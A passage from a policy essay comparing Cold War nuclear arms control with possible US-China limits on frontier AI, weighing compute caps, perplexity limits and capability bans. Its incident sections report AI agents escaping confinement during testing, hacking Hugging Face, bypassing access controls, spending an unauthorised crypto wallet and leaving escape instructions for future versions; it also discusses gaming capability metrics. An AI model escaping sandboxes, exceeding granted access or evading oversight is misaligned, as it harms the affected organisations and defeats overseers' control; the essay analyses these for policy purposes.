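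Scientists were also late to recognise the danger of nuclear winter. In 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to chill much of the planet. Later studies predicted less cooling, and researchers still disagree about how severe it would be. For three decades, the American and Soviet governments had planned for thermonuclear war without considering what might have been its deadliest effect. They still agreed to limit their missiles during that time. AI rivals may likewise be able to agree on limits without agreeing on every danger or becoming friends.

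### Why AI could teach faster or slower

Nuclear strategists had very little experience to test their theories against. When a general challenged Alain Enthoven, a young Pentagon analyst, about war plans, Enthoven replied that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. AI fails more often and on a smaller scale, so governments have more to study. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council in September that AI threatens global security.

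Scientific channels also already exist. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke at the same meeting. Leaders can also draw on the nuclear precedent instead of taking fifteen years to rediscover why rivals might want limits.

But precedents can mislead. Levy notes that five Western leaders invoked the lesson of Munich, that appeasement invites aggression, in crises as different as Suez and Vietnam. An official who wants to race could also cite the Cold War, crediting American victory to an arms race the Soviet Union could not afford.

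More incidents don't guarantee more agreement, because people interpret them through what they already believe. Governments could draw different lessons from the same summer's incidents. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open Chinese model instead. He concluded that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted shared reporting of incidents, and Amodei also wanted governments to verify one another's commitments.

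Commercial interest makes the warnings easier to dismiss. Roytburg observes that rich companies could most easily satisfy the safety regime OpenAI and Anthropic propose. Pakistan's representative warned that safety must not become a pretext for denying others the technology, which was partly a complaint about American controls on chip exports. The civilian nuclear industry distorted policy in a similar way, and it was a much smaller part of the economy than AI is likely to become.

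When Khrushchev asked for the facts about nuclear weapons, his own state had them, but the most important facts about AI belong to companies, which can withhold them, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. A foreign leader has even less information, and may suspect that alarming reports from a rival's companies are meant to slow down everybody else.

AI has also had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Any government could see what an atomic bomb did to a city, and Castle Bravo's victims were hard to dismiss. Leaders could not learn from permanent loss of human control, the worst outcome AI researchers fear, because nobody would be able to act on the lesson afterwards. They would have to learn from smaller failures and from theory. Adler's history shows that leaders can learn this way, but the experts he studied took about a decade to get from theory to a treaty.

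### What Trump and Xi say

AI risk has risen quickly on the agenda of the US and Chinese governments. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' coming meeting in Washington. On the morning of the meeting, 24 September, Donald Trump wrote of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi Jinping stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

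Trump's officials were already doing more than his post suggested. Earlier that week his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met the Chinese vice premier, and the Americans had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called these talks the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, although Biden's officials had held one in Geneva in May 2024.

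The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump still opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, but he now said superintelligence had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry also said Trump had called for cooperation on superintelligence, but that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

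In eight weeks, Trump thus went from wanting to leave superintelligence alone to calling for cooperation on it. This is very fast by nuclear standards, but it may not be learning. A president at a summit has reasons to sound agreeable, especially when he wants a trade deal, and the record of his call for cooperation comes from his hosts. He still opposed international rules. The proposal to share news of incidents came before his September post, so his public statements are a poor guide to what his government was considering.

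Xi's words are also ambiguous. His position in Shenzhen was not new, since he had called for shared rules and technical standards in July, and it serves Chinese interests. China has built its own international AI organisation with 29 member countries, and looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) lists new chip curbs among the disputes surrounding Trump's visit to Shenzhen. A country that is behind and short of chips has reason to favour restraint whether or not it fears AI.

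Both governments now appear to be at the stage of Levy's path where they consider new policies, and neither has accepted a limit on its own most advanced AI. Notifying a rival of incidents would be simple learning, a safer way to continue the same competition. The clearest sign of deeper learning would be a sacrifice, such as Washington holding back an American company's project because it was dangerous, or Beijing offering to open its datacentres to inspectors. The presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

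### Whether learning is slower than negotiation

In the nuclear case, learning took longer than negotiation. SALT opened sixteen years after Khrushchev's sleepless nights, and the negotiation took two and a half years. But the Soviets would probably have refused a freeze until they had a force that could survive an attack, whatever their leaders believed. According to Adler, Soviet writers were debating changes in military doctrine in 1964 and 1965, about when that force was becoming survivable. Learning may have added little to the delay, because it happened alongside the build-up. For the test ban, learning and negotiation took closer to the same time. Experts from the two blocs met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to detect tests, four years after Castle Bravo, and the treaty took five more years.

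Many leaders already say that AI could be dangerous, and that idea spreads quickly. Leaders take longer to learn that limiting their own country's AI projects would make the country safer. SALT I constrained its signatories relatively little, since each kept the missiles it thought essential and went on competing. Under a limit on the most advanced AI, the United States would have to give up some of a lead that its government values highly, which might require something closer to complex learning.

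Deterrence offers a way around part of this problem. If China could credibly threaten to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, an American president might accept limits without being persuaded that superintelligence was dangerous. He would only have to see that the project was likely to fail, and governments are better at this kind of simple learning. But he would have to believe the threat, and no state has yet made one clearly enough to convince him.

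On Christiano's forecast, a one-year negotiation had a 64 per cent chance of finishing in time. If the two governments took another year to decide that they wanted limits, the chance would fall to about 28 per cent. A four-year negotiation, which is Guest's pace, would probably fail even if they decided today, so faster learning would not be enough by itself. But diplomats can prepare to negotiate quickly, so learning is probably the slower step for now. It is certainly the less predictable one, because it depends on a few leaders who might change their minds in a week or not at all.

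## Whether a crisis would speed agreement

A frightening event could change leaders' minds faster than years of argument, and might also speed their negotiations. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, observes that states founded the League of Nations only after one world war and the United Nations only after another. The nuclear rivals' worst crisis is a closer test, because it ended without a war and was followed by two agreements within about nine months.

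### From Cuba to the test ban

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy sent warships to stop further deliveries and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. Neither leader fully controlled events. On 26 October a letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington, and the next day Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles and announced it over the radio to save time. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

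The hotline, a direct link between the two capitals, came first. American and Soviet diplomats agreed to it on 20 June 1963. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* quotes the American view that it was for crises moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed after what looked like almost no negotiation. On 10 June Kennedy announced talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev surprisingly replied on 2 July that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators met on 15 July and ten days later initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

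This is the best evidence that fear speeds up diplomacy, because the same two leaders had made no progress on the same dispute before the crisis. Afterwards they settled it in nine months. If AI rivals could agree as quickly after a scare, Guest's estimate of four years would be far too long.

### What the ten days left out

The three governments had been negotiating since October 1958. According to the National Security Archive, they failed for almost five years to agree on a ban covering every test. The main obstacle was underground explosions, which seismographs could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded such visits as spying.

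The crisis did narrow this gap. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, but the Americans would not go below seven. The U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note* reports that he withdrew the offer on the first day of the Moscow talks and said he would allow no inspections. The American and British negotiators, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, saw no use in arguing and accepted a ban that needed no inspections, as a first step towards a full one. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* also credits this narrower scope with opening the way to agreement.

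The West had proposed a draft of the narrower treaty in August 1962, two months before the crisis. ADST (2016), which collects interviews with American diplomats, attributes the speed of the Moscow talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, likewise traces the hotline to discussions that began in 1954, when the Soviets proposed safeguards against surprise attack. By early 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had both submitted disarmament drafts that provided for rapid communication between heads of state.

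Khrushchev had other reasons to settle. He was quarrelling with China, whose delegates were in Moscow that month, and fallout had worried people in many countries since Castle Bravo. He might have accepted a limited ban a year or two later without any crisis.

The treaty also required its signatories to give up little. Both superpowers went on testing underground, and the National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped them develop new weapons by making such tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit their arms race, though it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. The crisis may even have intensified the arms race. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American negotiator that the Americans would never be able to do this to his country again. The superpowers did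 not agree to limit the missiles themselves until more than nine years after the Cuban crisis.

### Crises that delayed agreement

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane deep inside its territory and captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The US government said the plane had been on a weather flight, and Khrushchev exposed the lie by revealing that he had the pilot. Until then a nuclear test ban had looked possible. In March the Soviets had accepted an American plan to ban all tests except small underground ones, provided that both sides also paused the small ones. Khrushchev, Eisenhower and the British and French leaders were expecting to discuss the number of inspections when they met in Paris two weeks after the shootdown. Khrushchev instead demanded an apology for the flight. Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed.

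Talks continued in Geneva, but the Soviets resumed testing in September 1961, and the treaty of 1963 covered less than the one under discussion in 1960. The U-2 affair made it embarrassing for Khrushchev to keep bargaining with a president who had just admitted spying on him, though the inspection dispute might have prevented the earlier treaty anyway.

The invasion of Czechoslovakia did similar damage to SALT. Johnson wrote in his memoirs, which CAFE quotes, that anything drastic there would derail the start of talks, "at least for a time". On the evening of 20 August 1968, Ambassador Dobrynin came to the White House and read Johnson a message from Kosygin. According to the CIA (1968) record of the meeting, the message blamed a conspiracy of "external and internal forces of aggression" against the Czechoslovak state. A clipping in the CIA's *From Washington Post, Friday, 23 Aug 1968* (1968)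 reports that while Dobrynin was reading, Dean Rusk was elsewhere in Washington telling a Democratic Party committee that he expected early and important arms talks with the Soviets.

The invasion kept talks from starting in the one period when both governments had been ready, though Nixon was responsible for much of the thirteen-month delay. Americans learned from it that Moscow would crush a neighbour, but nothing new about the danger of nuclear war. A president who hurried into talks would have seemed not to mind the invasion.

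### When a crisis helps

The Cuban crisis differed from those of 1960 and 1968 in how the leaders understood it. In the earlier and later crises, they mainly saw the other side as at fault. Over Cuba, each still blamed the other for starting the crisis, but both had seen events escape their control and recognized that a mistake might destroy them together. The negotiators in 1963 also had a usable text, though this was not enough by itself, since much of a treaty had existed in 1960. Both governments also survived the Cuban crisis, which might not be true of a crisis involving AI.

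An accident can speed agreement even when everyone knows whose fault it was. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and spread fallout across Europe, and Moscow made matters worse by hiding it. Within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. The drafters could work from guidelines on both subjects that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985. Soviet guilt didn't prevent agreement because nobody thought Moscow had caused the explosion on purpose. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did no harm abroad and produced no treaty.

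Neither Chernobyl convention limited reactors, and the hotline did not limit weapons. After a crisis, states seem more likely to agree to warn and help one another than to give something up. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and anyone who already knows how each crisis ended can find conditions that fit the outcome.

### Accidents, attacks and near-losses of control

An AI accident would mostly lead to domestic rules, in the developer's country or the victim's. It might lead rivals to agree on limits if the harm crossed borders and each thought its own systems could have caused similar harm. Even then, if one government paused development after an accident, the other might treat the pause as a chance to catch up.

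An incident that a rival caused, or seemed to have caused, would be more likely to speed up the race than to produce an agreement. Suppose an AI agent working for Chinese intelligence shut down part of the American power grid. Congress would sooner pay for better AI than ratify a treaty with Beijing. But governments may not be able to tell an attack from an accident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) draws a related distinction between accidental and adversarial incidents, and acknowledges that it doesn't explain how to tell them apart at the moment of detection.

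MAIM would make it harder for a crisis to speed agreement. Once states practised covert sabotage, each would have reason to suspect that its own accidents were sabotage, and a real saboteur could always claim that the victim had been careless. Deterrence could therefore keep accidents from serving as warnings that might help it mature into an agreement.

A near-loss of control would most resemble the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI spread across computers in many countries and governments barely managed to shut it down, they might worry less about which country's developer built it than about it happening again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case like this. Governments delete every copy of the system, and the United States and China, each afraid that the other will keep racing, agree to restrict the size of new training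 runs.

Rival governments could also respond to an AI crisis by racing, if each concluded that the other's developers were careless and that its own should build advanced AI first. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew what had nearly killed them in the Cuban missile crisis, but after an AI crisis nobody would be able to say exactly what had gone wrong. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, so nobody can analyse in detail what failed inside one.

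### Whether a warning would come in time

To serve as a warning, an AI has to be capable enough to frighten governments but not capable enough to defeat them. Suppose two years of progress at today's pace separate those levels. If takeoff made progress ten times as fast, AI would go from one to the other in less than two and a half months. Governments would have only that long to notice the incident, agree on what it meant and negotiate a limit. Even the Chernobyl conventions took five months. An AI able to plan ahead might also do nothing alarming until it was likely to succeed.

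Damaging incidents are already happening, before any fast takeoff. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported that an OpenAI agent escaped from confinement during a security test in July 2026, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on the company's disclosure page by mid-October. In one, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". On 18 June an agent took information without authorisation from an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

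These incidents were survivable, but OpenAI often noticed them late. In October it disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had not discovered until August or September. The model used the wallet on 26 June, and the company found out in September. In the tenfold speedup example, a delay like that would use up most of the time in which a warning could help.

Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether the Hugging Face hack would finally bring regulation. OpenAI tightened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. On 3 August, American state attorneys general wrote to the company about reports of earlier red flags. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, one was that an agent had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape. The essay calls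 it odd that anyone was surprised, because officials had already seen similar risks in public.

Australia's government did more, although it learned of the Medicare breach only in September. That month The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that laws starting in 2027 might require companies to report breaches. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes mandatory standards for every frontier AI company operating in the country, with financial penalties and rapid notification of "misaligned behavior". The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One is to consider criminal penalties, possibly including one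 for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model.

Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, yet the Australian government went from first notice to a fairly detailed plan in about two months. This suggests that an incident can serve as a warning without being a disaster. But Australia had no rival to persuade, and it has not yet passed the laws. It also had little reason to suspect an American company of attacking it on purpose, and it might have responded very differently to a Chinese agent in the same portal.

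*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) describes a channel between the rivals that could serve as a counterpart to the hotline, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. None of these responses limits how capable an AI can be built. Concern can also fade. *Architecture Without an Architect?* describes how the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain launched AI safety institutes on several continents. Within two years the British and American institutes had new names, and many people at the 2025 summit thought it was closer to a trade show.

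A bigger shock would hold attention longer, but it would have to come soon. Christiano's forecast implied a sixteen-month window. If a crisis led to a limited agreement in nine months, as the Cuban missile crisis did, it would have to happen within the first seven months of that window, or by about June 2027. Even this timetable assumes a draft that both sides could accept and a limit that needs no inspectors on the other side's territory. A limit on advanced AI would probably need some, and the Soviets would not accept even seven inspections a year after the Cuban crisis.

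## How new technology overtook SALT I and could overtake limits on AI

A quick agreement is of little use if new technology soon makes it irrelevant, as happened to half of SALT I. The ABM Treaty held back missile defences for thirty years, but the United States had tested technology that got around the Interim Agreement's limits on missiles nearly four years before the two countries signed it. If technology overtook limits on AI as quickly, rivals could sign them in the time available and still restrain very little.

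### More warheads on the same missiles

The Interim Agreement limited launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines, because satellites could count them.

| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

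The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these figures. Either country could add submarine launchers only by dismantling older launchers. To reach 710 submarine launchers, the Americans would have had to give up 54 old land-based missiles, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), so their total would have stayed at 1,710. The Soviet total could be about 650 higher.

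The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small powered stage, often called a bus. After the main rockets burn out, the bus releases the warheads one at a time, changing course slightly between releases to send them towards different targets. The Minuteman III, which the United States began deploying in 1970, carried three warheads. Putting it in 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher.

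The Americans benefited first. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan that the 1,710 permitted missiles accounted for about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviets. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, shows that this reassurance was brief. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. According to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*, the two countries' combined arsenals grew by 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I.

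MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying a silo. An attacker with single-warhead missiles uses up two for every one it destroys, while a single missile with eight warheads can destroy four. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 accurate warheads, about three for every American silo. The Interim Agreement later held the Soviets to a little over 300 missiles of that size but did not limit their warheads. With eight warheads each, those missiles could have carried more than 2,400, still over two for every American silo.

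### Why nobody banned MIRVs in time

Governments had only a short time in which they could have banned MIRVs and verified the ban with their existing means of inspection. Satellites or radar could probably have monitored a ban on flight tests. But a missile with several warheads looked the same from outside as a missile with one, so once testing was complete, checking a ban on deployment would have required inspectors whom the Soviets would not admit.

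The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 it had made seven test flights of Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more over the following year. The main SALT negotiations opened in April 1970, shortly before the Minuteman III entered service. The easiest time to ban MIRVs therefore lasted less than two years, and most of it had passed before the negotiators discussed any limits in detail.

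Some officials had seen the problem. In January 1967 State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new strategic weapons, which would have covered MIRVs. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed freezing MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon did not let him offer the plan to the Soviets.

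In April 1970, to satisfy Congress, the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs. Their proposal allowed production and required on-site inspections, which they expected the Soviets to reject. The Soviets responded with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and had no inspections. The American ban would have stopped the Soviets from developing a weapon the Americans had already tested, while the Soviet ban would have let the Soviets catch up.

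Kissinger later expressed regret. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) dates his best-known remark to a press briefing on 3 December 1974: "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, he said that Washington had not wanted to give up its only funded response to the Soviet build-up and had doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones. He also said that Washington had hinted at a ban, but Moscow ignored the hints. That claim is hard to believe, because Nixon had forbidden his delegation to raise the subject or explore Soviet views on it.

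The arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), thinks Kissinger and his colleagues knew what would happen and preferred freedom of action. The warnings of 1969 support him. But a ban might have failed even if Nixon had wanted one. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have made the Pentagon accept both a MIRV ban and sharp limits on missile defences, and then won Soviet agreement. Nobody tried to do this, so we can't know whether Hyland was right.

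The country that was ahead in the technology therefore declined to limit it and lost its lead within a few years. The United States is ahead in AI today and may also be tempted to decline limits.

### How the ABM Treaty differed

The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences before either country had deployed many of them. The Soviets had a system around Moscow, and the Americans later finished one site in North Dakota, which they mothballed in 1975. The treaty also banned developing missile defences based on ships, aircraft, satellites or mobile launchers, when such systems hardly existed. The two governments agreed to discuss limits on any future system that worked by new physical principles, such as lasers.

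This doesn't prove that early limits always work. Missile defences were expensive and performed poorly, so both governments gave up less by limiting them than they would have by limiting MIRVs. *SALT Treaties* credits the agreement with preventing a wasteful race in defences but says it failed to slow the growth of offensive missiles, largely because MIRVs remained unrestricted. The military had justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, but the United States kept deploying them even after the treaty ensured there would be few such defences.

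The two halves of SALT I suggest that limits fail when they count a proxy, something easier to measure than the danger itself, and new technology then makes the proxy a poor measure of the danger. Launchers were a good proxy for warheads while each missile carried one. But the danger depended on the number of launchers multiplied by the number of warheads per launcher, and the agreement fixed only the number of launchers.

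### Compute as a proxy for danger

The usual proxy for dangerous AI is the compute used to train it, but an AI's capability also depends on the developer's algorithms. Epoch AI uses the term "software efficiency" for improvements that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If *C* is the compute used and *e* is its efficiency relative to today, the effective compute is *C* × *e*. A cap limits only *C*, so effective compute can keep growing under the cap as *e* increases.

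Researchers estimated that the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year before the recent acceleration. At that rate, a fixed cap would let effective compute grow about 16-fold (3^2.5) over two and a half years, the length of the SALT I talks. At double the pace, each year would bring two years' worth of improvement, and effective compute would grow about 240-fold (3^5).

| Annual gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2.5 years | After 5 years |
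|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 | 16 | 240 |
| 9 times (double the pace) | 9 | 240 | 59,000 |
| 27 times (triple the pace) | 27 | 3,800 | 14 million |

Cotra reads METR's findings to mean that software may be improving two to three times as fast as before, which points to the lower two rows. Those rows' five-year figures are not forecasts. Researchers might run out of improvements, and a cap on large training runs would make it harder to test new methods at full scale. The number of warheads a missile could lift was also limited, but nobody knows where the corresponding limit lies for algorithms.

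A fixed cap on compute would still slow AI progress, because compute would otherwise grow. The size of the slowdown depends on how much progress comes from compute and how much from software. In Cotra's simplest case, each once contributed half a unit of progress, and software now contributes one and a half units while compute still contributes half. Stopping the growth of compute would have halved the old pace but would cut today's by only a quarter, leaving AI improving one and a half times as fast as it did before the acceleration.

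In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a proposal for compute limits, Finke (2026) acknowledges that a cap will not pause AI development, even if it is set below what developers commonly use, because algorithms and training data will keep improving.

One remedy is to lower the cap over time to hold effective compute steady. The cap would have to fall by two-thirds a year if efficiency triples annually, and by eight-ninths if it grows ninefold. A cap that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would reach about 6 × 10²⁴ after two and a half years in the slower case and 4 × 10²³ in the faster one. As it fell, many more organisations would have enough chips to exceed it, so inspectors would have more places to check.

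The negotiators would also have to guess correctly how fast to lower the cap. If each year the cap fell by two-thirds and efficiency grew ninefold, effective compute would still rise 16-fold over the period. Tying the rate to measured progress would be safer, but the best evidence about recent progress comes from inside the companies.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit could instead apply to the model itself. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by a measure called perplexity. He published OpenAI's own scores as a first step.

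Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower scores are better. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the model's loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large sample of text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10.

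A perplexity limit would close the loophole in a compute cap. If a developer found a way to train an equally good predictor with a third of the compute, the model's perplexity would be the same and the limit would still apply. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built a broader proposal on it. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the proposal's two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first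 threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. The proposal doesn't give a number for that threshold, say who would check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by being rewarded for good answers.

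Models with about the same loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. A third model, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan pointed out that a limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

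This is much the same mistake as counting missile silos. Reinforcement learning multiplies what a pretrained model can do without changing the number that the agreement limits, just as MIRVs multiplied what a missile could do without adding silos. Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted most of that progress.

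Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer might change its training so that a model predicted text worse without being less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model could be built never to use the letter Z, so it would assign zero probability to every token containing one and have infinite perplexity. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might disagree about subtler ones, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

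Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make AI more dangerous at a given level of capability, even if it slowed its progress. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

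### How much a perplexity limit would slow AI

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured progress outside pretraining for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their capability scores to their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. Progress outside pretraining was therefore 52 per cent as fast as overall progress, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

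If the same is true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit would cut the speed of progress roughly in half. That is better than the one-quarter reduction from a compute cap in Cotra's simplest case, though the two estimates come from different models and data. Ivanov is unsure whether his result would carry over. Developers under a perplexity limit would put their best people and most of their chips into the later stages of training, and those stages might then improve faster than they ever have.

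Even so, a flawed limit that halved the pace could give diplomats time to negotiate a better one. At 52 per cent of the current speed, Christiano's sixteen-month window would last about thirty-one months. In the earlier model, this raises the chance that a one-year negotiation finishes in time from 64 to 88 per cent, and the chance for a four-year negotiation from 9 to 29 per cent. Ivanov's interval gives a range of 76 to 95 per cent for the one-year negotiation. These figures assume that every leading developer, in both China and the United States, adopts the limit immediately and keeps to it.

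Larsen and colleagues likewise support the proposal despite its flaws, but they doubt it would stay effective for long. They think an existing pretrained model may already be good enough to become a superhuman AI researcher with later training, and that this researcher could probably build even smarter AI despite the limit.

### Limiting research as well as models

A successful limit creates another problem, which analysts call an overhang. Unused progress accumulates if developers keep inventing pretraining methods they cannot use. With efficiency tripling each year, two and a half years of unused methods would amount to a 16-fold increase in effective compute. Under a compute cap, developers would get that gain gradually as they applied the methods, but under a strict limit on capability, it would become available all at once if somebody broke the agreement.

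The overhang would also worsen the commitment problem. The longer the agreement lasted, the more each side would have to fear from the other's departure, because a state that broke it after two years could jump ahead quickly, while one that broke it after a month would gain little. Nuclear limits had a milder version of this danger, because a state that left an agreement still had to build the missiles.

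Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better pretraining methods too. This restriction most resembles the MIRV test ban that nobody adopted, which would have stopped the technology while it was still in development. It would be hard to define which research to restrict. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities, and ask which activities should count toward the limit.

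A good definition, they argue, must slow progress when companies obey it, withstand attempts to relabel the work, and be simple enough for experts to agree on. The safest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but it would also restrict safety research and access to existing models. They accept a narrower definition that sometimes covers harmless work, because missing dangerous work would be worse. They also leave out research that needs very little compute. This keeps the rules manageable but misses clever ideas that a few people work out on paper, and AI researchers may soon produce many of these.

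### Limiting what AI can do

The most direct remedy is to drop proxies and ban AI that can do particular dangerous things. Finke mentions AI that can copy itself without help, carry out cyberattacks above some level or do a large share of today's mental work. Developers could not use better algorithms to get around such a rule, because it would apply however they had built the system.

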